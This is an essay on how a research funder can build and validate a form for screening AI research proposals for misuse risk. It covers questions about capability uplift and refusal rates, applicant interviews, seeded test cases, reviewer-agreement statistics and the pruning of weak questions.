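Better reasoning might help a student revise, an engineer find a fault or a thief plan a robbery. The thief wouldn't depend on this method in particular, so the team can't name one attacker or one obstacle. If the funder insisted on a name, the team would have to invent a story, and the same story would fit any improvement to any model. "No single obstacle" should therefore lead to a few other questions:

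- How much computing does a model need to reach a given score with the method, and how much without it?
- Does the method raise scores on our hacking and biology tests by more than it raises scores on ordinary reasoning tests?
- Could someone apply it to a model that is already free to download, and at what cost?
- Does a model refuse harmful requests as often after the training as before?
- Who will first use the method on a large model, and will they repeat that model's safety tests?

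Two reasoning methods can get very different answers. One might slightly improve models for companies that own thousands of chips, while another might let anyone with $500 greatly improve a downloadable model. The second method deserves a full review even if reviewers can't name a specific attacker. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in arguing that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still easy to jailbreak.

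The review includes a question about refusals because developers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The framework cites research in which further training on common, harmless data had this effect. The university team can check its small models in an afternoon by sending them the same harmful requests before and after the training.

Results from small models may not hold for large ones, so the team's answers aren't conclusive. The framework recommends that developers repeat the affected tests whenever they materially change a model's training data, post-training methods, design, tools or type of release. Under this recommendation, a company that applied the new method to a leading model would have to test that model, and it could say who its users are and which safeguards it has. This arrangement fails if someone unknown to the team uses the paper's method without testing the resulting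 model.

None of these questions measures how much a method speeds up AI in general, which is the broadest concern. If ten methods each cut the computing needed for a given ability by 20%, together they would cut it by 89%, though no single method would look alarming. A funder can record each method's reduction and report the total. Deciding whether faster progress is desirable is up to the funder's leadership or a government, not the applicant.

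### Interviewing applicants about the wording

Before relying on the form, the funder should find out how applicants understand it. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a guide for health and social researchers, recommends drafting at least twice as many questions as the finished form needs. It then suggests holding 5 to 15 interviews, in two or three rounds, in which people answer the draft questions and explain their thinking aloud.

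*Development and Feasibility of the Headache-Related Light and Sound Sensitivity Inventories* gives an interview script that a funder could borrow. The interviewers asked, "What does this question mean in your own words?" They also asked people how they arrived at their answers and what they would change about the question.

On the illustrative form, one applicant might take "every copy" to mean the copies on the company's own servers, while another might include customers' backups. If their systems were identical, one could still answer "ten minutes" and the other "a month". The funder could fix this by adding "including customers' copies and backups" to the question.

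A few interviews can change a form a lot. The guide describes a team that dropped eight questions about drug use after interviewing seven people. Asking only whether people accept a wording is less useful. When Kaffee and colleagues showed language researchers a draft definition of dual use, 56% agreed with it, but most respondents found it too vague. Some wanted to know what "task" and "harmful" meant, and Kaffee and colleagues rewrote the definition.

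Interviews can also reveal how much thought went into an answer. *Unmet Expectations* reports that most of the life scientists surveyed thought their work had little potential for harm, but most had considered the risks of releasing information less than once a year. They may have been right, but a reviewer should give little weight to a "no" from someone who has hardly thought about the question. This is another reason to ask for evidence.

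### Seeded cases and their limits

A seeded case is an application that the funder writes, with an answer that specialists have agreed on in advance. The specialists should settle the answer without using the form, or the test will be circular. Greene and colleagues wanted seeded cases that were clearly safe or clearly dangerous, but the set should include borderline cases too.

Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are especially useful. The funder could describe the same flaw-finding agent twice, once as running on the company's servers and once as a free download. If reviewers treat the two alike, the questions about access and whether a release can be undone aren't working.

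Journals have run a similar test on their reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 *BMJ* reviewers. On average, reviewers found about three of the errors, or slightly fewer. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, which also describes planted errors in trial reports, says nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none. These reviewers were experts in the field, so a funder shouldn't assume that its own reviewers will notice a dangerous proposal just because the form contains the right facts.

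Reviewers who do well on seeded cases may do worse in ordinary work, where dangerous projects are much rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. In some experiments, the share of targets missed rose from 10% to 30% or 40%. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The effect also may not fully carry over to proposals, which take far longer to read than an X-ray takes to check. Still, a funder that tests its form on 20 dangerous and 20 safe cases should expect reviewers to miss a larger share of the dangerous ones when nearly every application is safe.

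The funder could instead mix a few seeded cases into the real applications. Airports do this by adding images of guns and explosives to the X-rays of travellers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of this on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary searches contained a T. For 50 of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra searches among the ordinary ones. Every extra search contained a T, and the researchers told the students afterwards where it was. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches than they did without the extra ones. The other 52 students improved by a similar amount with a single block of 50 extra searches, half of which contained a T.

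In a follow-up with two targets, T and O, the benefit depended on how often the extra searches contained the same letter. So if a funder seeds only hacking projects, its reviewers may get better at noticing hacking projects but not dangerous biology. Reviewers who expect seeded cases may also read more carefully than they otherwise would, which changes what the funder is trying to measure.

Testing review questions on clear-cut cases also exaggerates their accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a medical test looks better when researchers try it on "the sickest of the sick" and the healthiest of the healthy. It cites a review of 184 studies, which found that studies overestimated performance about threefold when they recruited patients and healthy people separately. A funder makes the same mistake if its dangerous cases all involve obvious weapons and its safe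 cases all involve simple tasks like counting bolts.

Seeded cases can't show how the form handles a danger that nobody has thought of, because somebody had to think of each danger to write the case. The agreed answers are also opinions, so if all the specialists underestimate the danger of a certain kind of project, reviewers who share the mistake will score full marks. Invented lies may be easier to spot than real ones, as with the mock crimes in lie-detector research.

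### Two reviewers working blind

Two reviewers should read each test case without seeing each other's answers or knowing which cases are seeded. A second reviewer may also improve the screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding breast screening with known cases caught no more cancers than having two people read each image.

Suppose two reviewers read 100 applications, a few of them seeded, and decide whether each answer is a reason for concern. The table shows invented results for the questions about access and obstacles.

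| | Access | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag | 6 | 1 |
| Only the first flags | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second flags | 4 | 4 |
| Neither flags | 86 | 91 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement, as kappa estimates it | 82% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

For access, each reviewer flags 10% of the applications, and kappa is (92 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.56.

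AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. If p is the average share that the reviewers flag, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), which comes to 18% for access. AC1 is therefore (92 − 18)/(100 − 18), or 0.90.

Statisticians disagree about which measure of agreement to trust when one answer is rare. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 medical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. The raters agreed 84% of the time, and AC1 was 0.88, but kappa was only 0.04. Zec and colleagues concluded that kappa was misleading and that AC1 might always be appropriate.

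That advice works badly for a screen. One of the three raters put no trials in the community group and the others put 4 and 6 there, so all three never agreed on a community trial. If "community" had meant "dangerous", the low kappa would have been a useful warning. In the table above, AC1 is slightly higher for the question about obstacles, although the reviewers agreed on only one of the nine applications that either flagged.

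The funder should report kappa and AC1 with the four counts. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the usual labels for kappa, such as "substantial", to AC1, so the funder should avoid doing this. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so the funder also has to compare their flags on the seeded cases with the agreed answers.

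### Dropping questions and testing again

The funder can also use the trial to decide which questions to drop. With 20 dangerous and 20 safe seeded cases, the funder can calculate each question's discrimination index, which is the share of dangerous cases the question flags minus the share of safe cases it flags. These results are again invented.

| Question | Dangerous cases flagged | Safe cases flagged | Index | Decision |
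|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it? | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 | Drop |
| Would it take more than a day to disable every copy? | 13 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.45 | Keep |
| Has nobody outside the team tested the safeguards? | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | −0.25 | Move to the full review |

The question about outside testing has a negative index because teams with dangerous systems often hire testers, while a team building a homework tutor sees no need to. It is still a good question to ask about a project that has been flagged for another reason.

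A funder should be more careful about dropping a question to which everyone answers no. If nobody in the trial has a sponsor under UN sanctions, the index for that question is zero, but a single yes next year could decide the outcome of a review. The question takes applicants a few seconds to answer, so the funder can keep it.

Some standard advice on questionnaires doesn't suit a risk form. In the guide for health researchers, a question is a candidate for deletion if its correlation with the rest of the scale is below 0.30. This makes sense for a depression scale, where every question should measure the same thing, but a risk form has to cover separate facts. For example, a dangerous model may be easy to withdraw after release, or impossible. Someone who followed the rule could keep five versions of the question about capability and delete the one about whether a release can be undone.

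Small trials also make some useless questions look good. Suppose the funder drafts 14 independent questions and each flags half of 40 cases at random. There is a 44% chance that at least one question will have an index of 0.3 or higher. The guide recommends developing a questionnaire on one sample and testing it on another, so the funder should hold back a second set of cases to test the questions that do well on the first.

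Once the form is in use, the funder should store the answers and regularly count how many applicants give each one. The Dutch Quickscan stores no answers, for security reasons, so its makers can't learn from its use which of the 15 questions everyone answers the same way. A funder could protect applicants and still keep the counts for each question, without names or project details.

Seeded cases go out of date as models improve. The flaw-finding agent succeeded 15 times, while the best available tool succeeded 6 times. If a free tool reaches 15 next spring, the agent will no longer add much, and the specialists will have to agree on a new answer for any case based on it. The funder will also need a harder test task once every applicant's system succeeds in 20 of 20 attempts.
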